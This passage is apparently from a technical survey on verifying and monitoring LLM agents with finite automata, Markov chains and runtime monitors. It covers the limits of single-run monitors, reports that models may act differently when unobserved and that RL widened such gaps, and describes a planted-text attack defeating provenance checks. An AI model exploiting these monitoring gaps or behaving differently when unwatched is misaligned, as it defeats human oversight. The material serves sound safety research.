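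An engineer can divide the agent's log into fixed blocks of 100 actions and allow at most five emails in each. Any 100 consecutive actions overlap at most two blocks, so an agent that follows this rule never sends more than ten emails in 100 consecutive actions. The machine stores only the position in the block and the number of emails sent in it so far, which takes at most 601 states, including one for violations. However, the new rule forbids some behavior that the original limit allows, such as sending six emails in one block.

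## Sorting safety-relevant behaviors by the abstraction they allow

The size of the smallest abstraction a behavior allows depends mainly on what a machine must remember to judge that behavior. The table sorts common safety requirements on this basis. The number of states is for a machine that reads a record and reports violations, except in the rows on predicting the agent and on comparing runs.

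In the last column, "theorem" means the classification follows from a proof about the rule itself, so it holds whatever model the agent uses. "Analogy" means the behavior resembles one covered by a proof. "Experiments" means the evidence comes from trained models.

| Behavior | What the machine tracks | States | Obstacle | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call a forbidden tool | Whether a call has occurred | 2 | None | Theorem |
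| Send nothing before an approval | Whether there has been an approval or a violation | 3 | None | Theorem |
| Anonymize personal data within three steps of fetching it | Steps since the fetch | 5 | None | Theorem |
| Never print a fixed 128-bit key | Longest partial match | 129 | None | Theorem |
| Send at most three emails in any 100 actions | Age of the latest emails | 161,701 | Grows quickly with the limit | Theorem |
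| Delete only approved files, out of 50 | Which files have approval | 2^50 + 1, or 3 per file | Too large as one machine | Theorem |
| Obey the prompt's marks for 40 tools | All the marks | At least 2^40, or 4 per tool | Too large as one machine | Theorem |
| Never contradict an earlier answer to any of 30 yes-or-no questions | All answers so far | 3^30 + 1, or 4 per question | Too large as one machine | Theorem; analogy for free text |
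| Never print a 128-bit key that the user supplies | The key | At least 2^128 | Too large | Theorem |
| Send one message per approval | Unused approvals | No finite number | Counting | Theorem |
| Every delegated task reports back, at any depth | Open tasks | No finite number | Nesting | Theorem |
| Tell from its code whether a program will ever delete a file | Everything the program might do | No finite number | Undecidable | Theorem |
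| Predict the agent's next action | Everything that influences it | Unknown, probably huge | Recall, learning from the prompt, drift | Experiments and analogy |
| Act the same whether or not anyone is watching | Two runs at once | Up to n² for a surrogate with n states | Single runs cannot decide it | Theorem |
| Be honest, have good intentions | Unknown | Cannot be counted | No specification | None |

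### Simple rules for complicated agents

A rule about an agent's calls may need only three states even when the agent is too complicated for any compact surrogate. Proving that the agent obeys the rule doesn't always require a surrogate of its language model. An engineer can over-approximate the model by assuming it might do anything the surrounding program permits, then check whether that program alone prevents violations.

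*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks rules for agents whose steps follow a fixed graph. Some nodes call a language model, some call tools, and some wait for a person. The checker ignores the model's text and assumes that the agent can take every branch. It then searches all reachable pairs of a node and a state of the automaton that encodes the rule. Across 18 sample workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, the largest search covered 24 pairs. In one workflow, the checker found that a draft email could skip human review, which had not happened in any of ten random runs.

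The checker may also report paths that the model would never take, and Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Many agents have no fixed graph. If the model can call any tool at any time, the over-approximation includes violations of almost every rule, so another program has to check each call before it takes effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves for one such system that a compliant record stays compliant after any call the system allows, whichever model proposes the call.

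These proofs don't show that the agent does its job well, since an agent that does nothing also obeys the rule against sending mail without approval. Whether a medical agent recommends the right dose depends on what its model knows and how it interprets the prompt, so a machine that predicts the recommendation may need an enormous number of states. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for the rules. Experiments show that trained models copy text, recall facts and adapt to rules in their prompts, and there are proofs of how many states a machine needs to do each of these perfectly. Applying those numbers to a deployed agent is an analogy, because nobody knows everything in its prompt that affects its next action.

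### Rules that need only a few states

Xavier and colleagues wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy and software deployment, all of which fit seven patterns. Forbidding a call takes two states. Requiring one action to follow another takes three, or k + 2 if it has to follow within k steps. Requiring a chain of n actions takes n + 1. The researchers wrote the policies themselves and made sure to use every pattern, so the fit doesn't show how often real policies are this simple.

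Combining rules into a single machine multiplies their numbers of states. Fifteen rules with three states each could need 3^15 states, or about 14 million. If the checker handles the rules one at a time, it needs only 45.

A machine can detect some violations only by adding up several actions. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was acceptable by itself. It still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs with a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation. If the limit is k items, adding them up takes k + 2 states.

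Even a small machine can check a rule only if the record contains the relevant facts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, applied rules such as "no destructive action without an earlier approval" to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The records contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In runs with GPT-4o, they caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. In the banking tasks, where harmless runs often move money too, they flagged 79.2% of harmless runs.

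Attackers can also tamper with the record. Some rules depend on where a value came from, such as whether the account number for a payment came from a trustworthy source. One planted line of text defeated a simple check of this kind in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues stopped the attack by tying each value to the lookup that produced it.

Someone also has to decide which events count as approvals. If a person writes "Fine by me, unless Ann objects", the three-state automaton doesn't determine whether this is an approval. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to label natural-language events. The rule is still small, but the verdict now depends on the language model, which may have no compact abstraction.

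### Rules that grow with the prompt

Kekatos and colleagues write rules of the form "for every object, an irreversible action on it requires an earlier approval for it". An engineer can check such a rule one object at a time, as with the earlier rules about recipients and tools. If the objects are files, no finite machine can cover an unlimited number of them, although each file needs only three states.

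Consistency with earlier statements is similar in simple cases. If an agent answers 30 unrelated yes-or-no questions and must never contradict itself, a separate machine for each question needs four states (not yet answered, yes, no, contradicted).

Statements that depend on each other are harder to check. An agent might tell one colleague that Ann speaks before Bob, another that Bob speaks before Carl, and a third that Carl speaks before Ann. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three are not, so a machine that compares two statements at a time misses the contradiction. For 15 speakers, a correct machine needs at least one state for each possible order, about 1.3 trillion states in all. Two orders can't share a state because they place some pair of speakers differently, and a further statement about that pair would contradict only one of the orders.

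The classification applies to promises in ordinary prose only by analogy. An agent that makes many independent promises has to remember them all, as it would facts, but nobody has an exact rule for when two passages contradict each other. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* covers only finite sets of states and leaves open how to extend its theory to conversations that can mention any number of things.

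A monitor that watches one run at a time can keep its automaton small by storing values outside it. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps counters and remembered values in ordinary memory. For a refund, it could store the approved amount, check whether the requested amount matches, and pass only the result to the automaton. As with the user's key, this doesn't help a model checker that has to cover all runs in advance.

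### Rules with no finite bound

An engineer who doesn't want to cap the number of approvals or the depth of delegation can sometimes choose a different rule. Pandey and colleagues require an agent to have its delegated authority confirmed again before using it. A machine for one agent then needs only three states (not confirmed, confirmed, violated), however long the delegation chain is. This rule prevents agents from using expired authority, but it doesn't ensure that they report back on every task.

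How hard it is to check a program that an agent writes depends on whether the check happens before or during the run. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always determine from a program's code whether the program will ever delete a file. But if the computer records every file operation, a two-state machine can track whether the program has deleted a file so far.

### Rules that compare several runs

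No single run can show that an agent behaves differently when nobody is watching. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) distinguish properties of individual runs, such as "no writing to the network after reading a file", from properties of a system's whole set of runs, which they call hyperproperties. One hyperproperty is that the average response time over all runs must be below one second, so a slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

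Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose two slots are free, and the assistant offers the first if another appointment is an ordinary meeting and the second if that appointment is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but anyone who knows the pattern can infer from an offer of the second slot that there is an interview.

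Their rule excludes this by comparing every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and other non-sensitive input, and hi(t) is the sensitive information. D selects the part of hi(t) that may influence the output, in this case which slots are free. obs(t) is the output, and α selects the part of it that matters, such as the slot offered. For an agent that must ignore whether anyone is watching, hi(t) is whether an observer is present, and D selects none of it.

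Pandey and colleagues prove that a checker that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of such a rule. Any run could come from a system that always produces that same run. That system would obey the rule, because there would be no different run to compare it with, so flagging the run would be a false alarm. The checker can therefore never flag anything.

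The researchers tested nine language models as judges, first showing them the assistant's actions one at a time. Eight models approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked an action in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 trials, and one detected it in 17.

A checker that may make mistakes can do somewhat better. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measures its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations it flags and the share of compliant runs it approves. A checker that sees one run can reach at most ½ + ½TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the compliant and the violating runs. If the distance is 0.2, the limit is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking language models to imagine the second run didn't help; their balanced accuracy was 50.4%. With a real second run and a rule for comparing the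 two, it rose to 90.0%.

Experiments suggest that this type of rule matters for real models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to make it less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, this made harmful actions more likely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) refers to experiments in which the size and direction of this effect varied between models. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a purpose-built model, reinforcement learning greatly widened the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance, although the reward did not favor such a gap.

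With a faithful finite abstraction, a checker can decide whether a rule about pairs of runs holds. It runs two copies of the abstraction side by side, one with an observer and one without, and searches for a pair of states in which their outputs differ. As *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) explains, this turns a rule about all pairs of runs into an ordinary rule about the combined machine. An abstraction with 1,000 states gives at most a million pairs. The abstraction must cover both monitored and unmonitored runs. If an engineer builds it only from records of monitored runs, the search can't reveal what the agent does when unmonitored.

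An over-approximation can prove a rule about all pairs of runs, because removing runs never creates a new pair. But it can't prove every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A second system that always outputs the secret bit reveals it completely, even though every run of this system is also a run of the first.

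Language model outputs are random, so two runs can differ by chance, and the rule has to compare probabilities. Xu proves that if both conditions can produce the same outputs, no finite number of runs can show with certainty that the conditions differ. Reliably detecting a difference of size ε can take on the order of 1/ε² runs per condition, or about 10,000 for a difference of one percentage point. If an engineer has a faithful Markov chain for each condition, a computer can calculate the probability of a given violation in each and compare the two.

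The comparison also depends on which differences count. Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6, working as a scheduling assistant, let confidential reasons influence its offers. Their first analysis found a significant difference. But when they read the outputs, they saw that the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their program had counted a word that appeared in only one phrasing. After correcting this, they found no violations in 80 trials, so the violation rate is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

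### Behaviors without a specification

A machine that checks for honesty or good intentions needs an exact rule that separates acceptable records from unacceptable ones, and nobody has such a rule. This problem comes before any counting, so neither a bigger computer nor a limit on the length of the text would solve it.

A lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but a record of actions and text doesn't contain the speaker's beliefs. Xavier and colleagues exclude truthfulness from what their method can prove, and Kekatos and colleagues exclude all rules that depend on the meaning of free text.

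Written principles are not precise enough either. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow principles written in ordinary language. Dantas and colleagues point out that its 58 principles can conflict, and that there is no formal way to prove that a model complies with any of them.

Language models can translate requirements into formal languages, but not reliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote formal descriptions of planning problems. Its descriptions were valid in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% described the intended problem. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Newer models may do better, but if a translation is wrong, a checker can still produce a correct proof of the wrong property.

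An engineer can make the rule against leaking secrets exact by choosing a program that decides what counts as a leak. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* uses such a program, called a judge. The judge can recognize translations and encodings of the secret, but only those it can decode, and the definition excludes leaks that no efficient program can decode. A judge given only the output may also report a leak when the model merely repeats something the user typed.

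With a judge, the question has a definite answer, but sampling may not find it. The paper's experiments included 30 combinations of a model and a planted secret in which at least one of 4,096 prompts caused a leak. Testing a random 256 of the 4,096 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of these combinations.

An engineer can also specify some parts of honesty. For example, an agent must not report that it has sent an email unless the record shows that it did. If the agent reports through a fixed form, a finite-state machine needs only three states to check this rule for one email. But an agent can obey the rule and still mislead its user, for instance by not mentioning that the email went to the wrong person.

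Intentions are harder to specify because different intentions can lead to the same actions. One agent may ask for approval because it accepts the rule, and another because it expects someone to check. Comparing monitored with unmonitored runs can distinguish the two agents if they ever act differently. If their outputs are the same in every possible situation, no abstraction of their outputs can tell them apart, however many states it has.

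## Building a surrogate from a running model

An engineer can write the automaton for an exact rule by hand, but one that describes a model's behavior has to be derived from the model itself, and the model's weights don't contain a list of states. Methods for building one differ mainly in what they use as a state. Some methods group inputs that have the same continuations, some cluster the model's internal activations, and some record a few hand-chosen facts about an agent's situation.

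### Learning an automaton from queries

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the system accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a string on which the automaton and the system differ. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but because L* can choose its queries, it finds the smallest correct automaton in time polynomial in the automaton's number of states.

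Suppose the system is a black box that enforces the original mail rule, and the only actions are a ("approve") and s ("send"). L* fills in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. An entry is 1 if the box accepts the prefix followed by the continuation.

1. The only column at first is the empty continuation. The box accepts the empty sequence and "a" but rejects "s". The row for "s" differs from the row for the empty sequence, so "s" becomes a second state.
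2. The box also rejects "sa" and "ss", so the second state never leads back to the first. L* proposes a two-state automaton that rejects every sequence with a send in it.
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample "as", which the box accepts.
4. L* adds "as" and its beginnings to the table. The empty sequence and "a" have the same row, yet a further "s" leads to rejection after one and acceptance after the other. They can't share a state, so L* adds a column for the continuation "s".

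| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by "s" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| s | 0 | 0 |
| as | 1 | 1 |

The table now has three different rows, which are the states unapproved, approved and violated. A second equivalence query confirms the automaton. The whole run takes 14 different membership queries.

L* separates two prefixes only after finding a continuation that distinguishes them, so if all the answers to its queries are correct, it never proposes more states than the behavior needs. If an engineer stops it early at 10,000 states, the behavior needs at least 10,000.

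### Replacing the equivalence query

Answering a membership query only takes a run of the language model. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly for a large transformer, so practical versions of L* need a substitute.

The simplest substitute is testing. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in extracting simple models from trained recurrent networks and transformers. According to Garat, Iturbide and colleagues, who took part, one track used classifiers and the other used language models. The winning entry, which Aichernig co-wrote, treated the networks as black boxes and searched for counterexamples by testing. If a network and a finished automaton agree on 3,000 random strings, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most 0.1% of strings drawn the same way. They could still disagree on strings that the random generator rarely produces.

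*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) also uses the transformer's activations, adapting a method that Weiss and colleagues developed for recurrent networks. The method divides the space of activations just before the output layer into regions and treats each region as a state, which gives a second, rougher automaton. A program then searches this automaton and the one from L* side by side. If the L* automaton and the transformer disagree on a string, that string is a counterexample. If one region corresponds to two different L* states, the program splits the region. When it finds no more conflicts, it accepts the L* automaton.

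*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer and then extracts an automaton from that network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton's states then reflect the recurrent network's activations rather than the transformer's.

Activations can identify states only as well as the model has learned to separate them. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers on languages with known automata. For two languages the transformers learned perfectly, a linear classifier could separate the automaton's states in the activations. For a third, the best per-token accuracy was 98.3%, and the states overlapped.

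### What extraction found in small transformers

Adriaensen and Maene trained one-layer transformers on seven languages of binary strings, three times each. The training strings had 32 symbols and the test strings 100. For the six star-free languages, the program recovered exactly the intended automaton in 17 of 18 runs, usually in less than a third of a second.

But an extracted automaton can match the intended one and still differ from the transformer. One language describes moves left and right on a row of three squares. The transformers gave the correct square at only 95% of the last ten positions in the test strings, while the extracted automaton was always correct and so predicted none of their mistakes. A checker that used this automaton could therefore approve a model that makes those mistakes.

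The seventh language was parity, which the transformers did not learn beyond the training length. On average, they made their first mistake after about 17 symbols. The extracted machines agreed with them at only 49.6% of the last ten positions. One of the three searches reached the 30-second limit, but the other two finished within a quarter of a second. If both of those had returned faithful machines, the average agreement would have been at least about 67%, so at least one of them must have accepted an unfaithful machine.

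The extracted machines also showed that transformers trained only on strings from the language did not model the "garbage" state, where an automaton stays once a string has become illegal. Accuracy scores can miss this gap. When the automaton represents a safety rule, the garbage state records a violation. Adriaensen and Maene point out that training only on legal strings resembles language modeling.

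An L* automaton isn't guaranteed to be either an over-approximation or an under-approximation of the model. Merging two prefixes that a longer test would have separated can add behaviors the model doesn't have and remove behaviors it does have.

Large vocabularies are another obstacle, because the table needs a row for every pair of state and next symbol. For an automaton with 100 states and 50,000 tokens, that is five million rows, and every entry requires a run of the model.

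### Restricting GPT-2 to a few symbols

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, made the vocabulary manageable by combining GPT-2 with a guiding automaton that allows only certain symbols at each step. Their algorithm also learns from queries, but it compares probability distributions for the next symbol instead of yes-or-no answers. It treats two distributions as equal if they fall into the same cell of a grid, which avoids the earlier problem with tolerances, where A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C. However, two almost identical distributions can fall on different sides of a grid line and get separate states.

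In one test, the guide allowed only digits, and GPT-2 and the learned automaton each generated 10,000 decimal numbers between 0 and 1. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the two sets. In a second test, the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens. The two sets still matched when sorted into ten bins but clearly differed when sorted into 20, so an engineer who ran only the coarser test would have accepted the automaton.

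The result also depends on how the program splits text into tokens. The researchers let GPT-2 complete "The man was trained in" with one of ten fields and kept the two most likely. With one tokenizer setting, these were medicine (57%) and engineering (43%). With another, which differed only in how it handled the space before a word, they were art (72%) and math (28%). Anyone using such an automaton to study bias would reach different conclusions about the same model depending on the tokenizer setting.

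The states contain no information about text that the guide forbids. Keeping only the most likely symbols removes more behaviors, and merging similar distributions can add some, so this automaton is also neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation.

### Spectral learning

Spectral learning builds a weighted automaton from the Hankel matrix, the table of values for all combinations of prefix and continuation. Agarwal and colleagues describe the procedure for language models:

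1. Choose a maximum length θ, and list all strings up to that length as both prefixes and continuations.
2. Fill in the matrix H, where each entry is the model's value for the prefix followed by the continuation.
3. Approximate H by a matrix of rank r, using the singular value decomposition H ≈ U D Vᵀ. This keeps the r strongest patterns in the table and drops the rest.
4. For each token x, fill in a second matrix H_x, in which x stands between the prefix and the continuation.
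5. Compute the update matrix for x as M_x = D^(−1/2) Uᵀ H_x V D^(−1/2).

Suppose a model writes only the letter "a" and stops with probability ½ before each letter. It produces the empty text with probability ½, "a" with ¼ and "aa" with ⅛. With θ = 1, the rows of H are (½, ¼) and (¼, ⅛). The second row is half the first, so the rank is 1. Every entry of H_a is half the corresponding entry of H, so M_a = ½. The automaton stores a single number and halves it with each "a", which gives the correct probability for texts of every length.

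For a real vocabulary, the table is far too large. With 50,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, there are about 2.5 billion prefixes and as many continuations, so H has about 6 × 10^18 entries, which would take up 25 exabytes at four bytes each. The procedure also needs 50,000 more matrices of the same size, one for each token. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sampling rows and columns instead, and Golowich and colleagues also built their low-rank tables from samples. But a good fit on the sample doesn't bound the error on strings outside it.

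Even the complete table would provide little information about long texts. If γ is the automaton's ℓ1 error on texts of up to θ tokens, and δ is the probability that a text is longer, the bound on the total error includes the terms γ + 2δ. Almost everything a language model writes is longer than two tokens, so with θ = 2, δ is close to 1 and the bound is close to 2, the maximum ℓ1 distance between two probability distributions.

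The r numbers the automaton carries leave out the weaker patterns in the table, which may include a rare violation. The approximation can be too high for some texts and too low for others, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the model's probabilities. The procedure also allows negative weights, and the automaton can give some texts a negative "probability".

### A recurrent network for a single query

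Agarwal and colleagues present spectral learning as the second step of a reduction from transformers to weighted automata. In the first step, they turn attention into a recurrent network. At position n, attention computes

h_n = Σ v_i exp(q_n · k_i) / Σ exp(q_n · k_i), with both sums over i = 1, …, n

Here k_i and v_i are the key and value stored for token i, and the query q_n at position n determines how much weight each earlier token gets. A recurrent network can reproduce h_n exactly by keeping the two running totals described earlier, one for each sum.

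But both totals are for the single query q_n. The next token has a new query, q_{n+1}, which gives the earlier tokens different weights, so the new totals can't be computed from the old ones. If the query at "send" gives the most weight to approvals and the query at "ask" gives the most weight to names, a total dominated by approvals is useless for finding a name. The network would have to recompute the totals from the start of the text, so it needs to store the whole text.

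The surrogate could instead keep separate totals for every possible query. In a one-layer transformer without position encodings, the query depends only on the current token, so one pair of totals for each of 50,000 tokens is enough. If each vector has 4,096 entries, that is about 205 million numbers. In deeper layers, the query also depends on the preceding text, and the number of possible queries can be astronomically large. The earlier proof that fixed-precision transformers are finite-state relies on storing totals for all of them, which is one reason the resulting automaton can be so large.

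The theorem holds for one attention layer at one position, but it doesn't give a compact state for a whole transformer. Spectral learning doesn't need it, because an engineer can fill in the Hankel matrix by running the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential complexity has kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

### Clustering activations

*ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2026) avoids both the large vocabulary and the large table by building a small Markov chain from a model's activations. It uses the chain to detect harmful prompts and conversations.

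The researchers start with 256 safe and 64 harmful prompts, each with and without a response, and record the activations in the model's middle layer. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the activations for each input can be a list of 4,096 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these lists vary most, and the researchers keep the top eight, so each input has eight coordinates. The k-means clustering algorithm then sorts the inputs into 32 groups, which are the states of the chain.

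A state's score is the share of safe inputs in its group. The researchers also follow the safe inputs token by token and count how often one state leads to another, which gives the transition probabilities. To judge a new input, the program adds the scores of the input's last few states and the probabilities of the transitions between them, then flags the input if the total is below a threshold.

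In one example, the input asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. Its last five states have scores of 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.12, and the moves between them have probabilities of 0.88, 0.88, 0.01 and 0.00. These add up to about 4.8, which is below the threshold of 5.34, so the program flags the input. The low scores at the end and the unusual move into the low-scoring state both reduce the total.

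Across six open models, the program scored a randomly chosen safe prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmful one 97.5% of the time, and 98.5% for complete conversations. These tests used the same collections of prompts as the training data. On harmful inputs from other collections, the program caught 87% with the threshold that had worked best in training. It caught 35% of prompts that attackers had disguised, for example with misspellings or role-playing, and 14% in the most difficult collection.

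Choosing directions related to safety helped. ReGA caught 81% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection, compared with 21% for a chain built from the models' activations in general. This supports the idea that a small abstraction has to be specific to one behavior. However, principal component analysis doesn't use the labels "safe" and "harmful", so the eight directions may partly reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as style. That would help explain why disguised prompts are so much harder to catch.

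The states leave out the tokens and everything in the activations outside these eight directions. Because the transitions come only from safe inputs, the chain describes what safe text normally looks like inside the model. It doesn't describe how the model responds to harmful requests, so a model checker can't use it to calculate the probability of a harmful answer. ReGA is useful as an alarm, but it can't support a proof about the model's behavior because the chain neither over-approximates nor under-approximates that behavior.

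### Markov chains over hand-chosen facts

With agents, an engineer can track the situation instead of the model's activations. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this using predicates, statements that are either true or false at each moment. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each possible combination of true and false values is a state.

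Their program, ProbGuard, records the agent at work and counts the moves between states. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of them, so that move has a probability of 16.8%. Some possible moves may never occur in the records, so the program adds one to the count of every move the engineer considers possible. If a state occurred 100 times and has four possible successors, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/104, or about 1%.

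While the agent is running, a model checker calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If this falls below a threshold, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. Wang and colleagues tested both on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
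| Warning below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |

The warning worked much better than stopping at the same threshold, because the agent could often correct its plan and continue.

They also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, the program raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. With a threshold of 70%, the longest warning was 38.66 seconds, but the program also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so only the results for the lower threshold are informative.

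The predicates determine what the chain can predict. In the stove example, the state includes only whether the limit has passed, not how long the agent has been away, so the chain gives the same risk after one minute as after nine. For traffic rules with deadlines, Wang and colleagues solve this by adding a countdown. A rule with a limit of 100 steps needs 103 countdown states, which the program combines with the states of the chain.

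Other gaps are harder to notice. If an agent hurries after a user has complained, and no predicate tracks complaints, the chain averages over hurried and unhurried behavior. Wang and colleagues derive how many records are needed to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000, but the experiments used 30 per task. More records reduce sampling error, but the guarantee assumes that the current state contains everything relevant from the past, so it doesn't cover missing predicates.

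Adding one to every count makes the chain include moves that never occurred in the records, which brings it closer to an over-approximation. But the chain still includes only states that occurred in the records, and its estimated probabilities can be too low or too high. For the driving tests, Wang and colleagues used the plain frequencies, so that chain also lacked every move that hadn't occurred. Neither version's estimated risk is an upper bound on the real risk.

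### Agents without memory in a small world

If the environment is small and an engineer knows its rules exactly, no estimation is necessary. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, consider agents that see only the current state. Their program describes the state in a prompt, runs the language model and converts its answer into an action. The rules of the environment then give the possible next states and their probabilities. The program repeats this for each new state until it finds no new ones, and a model checker analyzes the finished chain.

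In one task, the agent has to cross a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five small open models had a 96% to 98% probability of falling in, compared with 18% for a program trained specifically for such tasks. The fifth, Mistral, had a probability of zero because it stayed near the start. Its chain had only four states, and the goal is six moves from the start, so Mistral could never have reached it.

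The chain describes the model together with the program around it. In another task, for example, a taxi must not run out of fuel. DeepSeek-R1 passed, but two of its answers contained no valid action. In such cases the program can substitute a default action, and a different default might change the result.

Running the language model takes most of the time. The frozen lake has only 17 states, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, took over four hours to process them on an ordinary computer. In a simplified stock market, the chain for Llama 3.2 had 691 states and a 15% probability of bankruptcy. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the five-hour limit on the same market.

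Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always led to the same answer. The chain then contains all of the agent's behaviors and no others. If a deployed agent samples its answers freely, the chain contains only one of the actions the agent might take in each state. The chain is then an under-approximation, and a verdict of "safe" applies only to the actions it includes. Covering all the actions requires the model's token probabilities, which the software in this study did not provide.

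Most agents also have memory, which makes the number of possible prompts grow quickly. If the prompt for the frozen lake also listed the agent's last five positions, there would be up to 17^6 different prompts, or about 24 million, although the rules of the lake would make many of them impossible. DeepSeek-R1 takes about 15 minutes per prompt, so running even one in a thousand of these would take more than eight months.

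## Carrying a verdict from the surrogate back to the model

A model checker's verdict is about the surrogate. To apply it to the model, an engineer needs a bound on how far the two can differ. Query learning, clustered activations and frequency counts don't provide one, because each can add behaviors the model lacks and omit ones it has. The pipeline that Spieker and colleagues used on the manufacturing planner provides a bound because it takes every probability directly from the model and records how much it leaves out.

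### Unrolling a model into a chain

The pipeline builds a separate Markov chain for each prompt, starting from a state that contains only the prompt. It runs the model, creates a new state for every next token with a probability of at least 0.5%, and repeats this for each new state. The probability of all other tokens goes into a sink, a state that the chain never leaves. A path also ends in a sink if its total probability falls below 0.01%, if it reaches 20 tokens without finishing, or if it breaks the output format.

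The remaining paths are complete outputs. Another program labels each one according to the specification, for example as a correctly ordered or misordered plan. Every move adds a token, so the chain has no loops, and a model checker can calculate the exact probability of each label in a single pass from the ends of the paths back to the prompt.

### The interval

Let φ be a property of complete outputs, such as "the plan is misordered". P_M(φ) is the probability that the model's output has this property, and P_D(φ) is the probability in the chain. R is the total probability in the sinks for rare and overlong paths. Then

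P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + R

The lower bound holds because every complete output in the chain is a real output of the model, with the same probability. Any other output with the property must have left the chain at some point, so its probability is in a sink. In the worst case, everything in the sinks has the property, which gives the upper bound.

R excludes the sink for malformed text because no continuation can repair that text. If malformed text can also violate the rule, as with "never print the key", the engineer has to add the sink to R.

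Suppose the mail agent writes a short plan after a request for approval has timed out. The first step is "ask" with probability 90%, "wait" with 9% and "send" with 0.4%, and the other 0.6% is spread over many rarer steps. After "wait", the agent asks 97% of the time and sends 3% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5%, the chain drops "send" as a first step along with the rarer steps, so R is 1%. The only violation left in the chain is "wait, send", which has probability 0.09 × 0.03 = 0.27%. The true probability of a violation is therefore between 0.27% and 1.27%.

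Now suppose the agent always asks after waiting. The chain contains no violation, so the checker reports a probability of zero, but the agent still sends without approval in at least 0.4% of its plans. The interval from 0% to 1% is correct, but reporting only the zero would be misleading. P_D is a cautious estimate for a desirable property but an optimistic one for a violation, so the engineer has to use the upper end of the interval for violations.

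If the interval is too wide, the pipeline reopens the most probable dropped branches and checks the chain again. This adapts the refinement method described earlier for hardware, but it picks branches by probability instead of following a spurious counterexample. In the original example, the largest dropped branch is "send", at 0.4%. Reopening it confirms a violation, so the interval becomes 0.67% to 1.27%. If the branch had been harmless, the interval would have become 0.27% to 0.87%.

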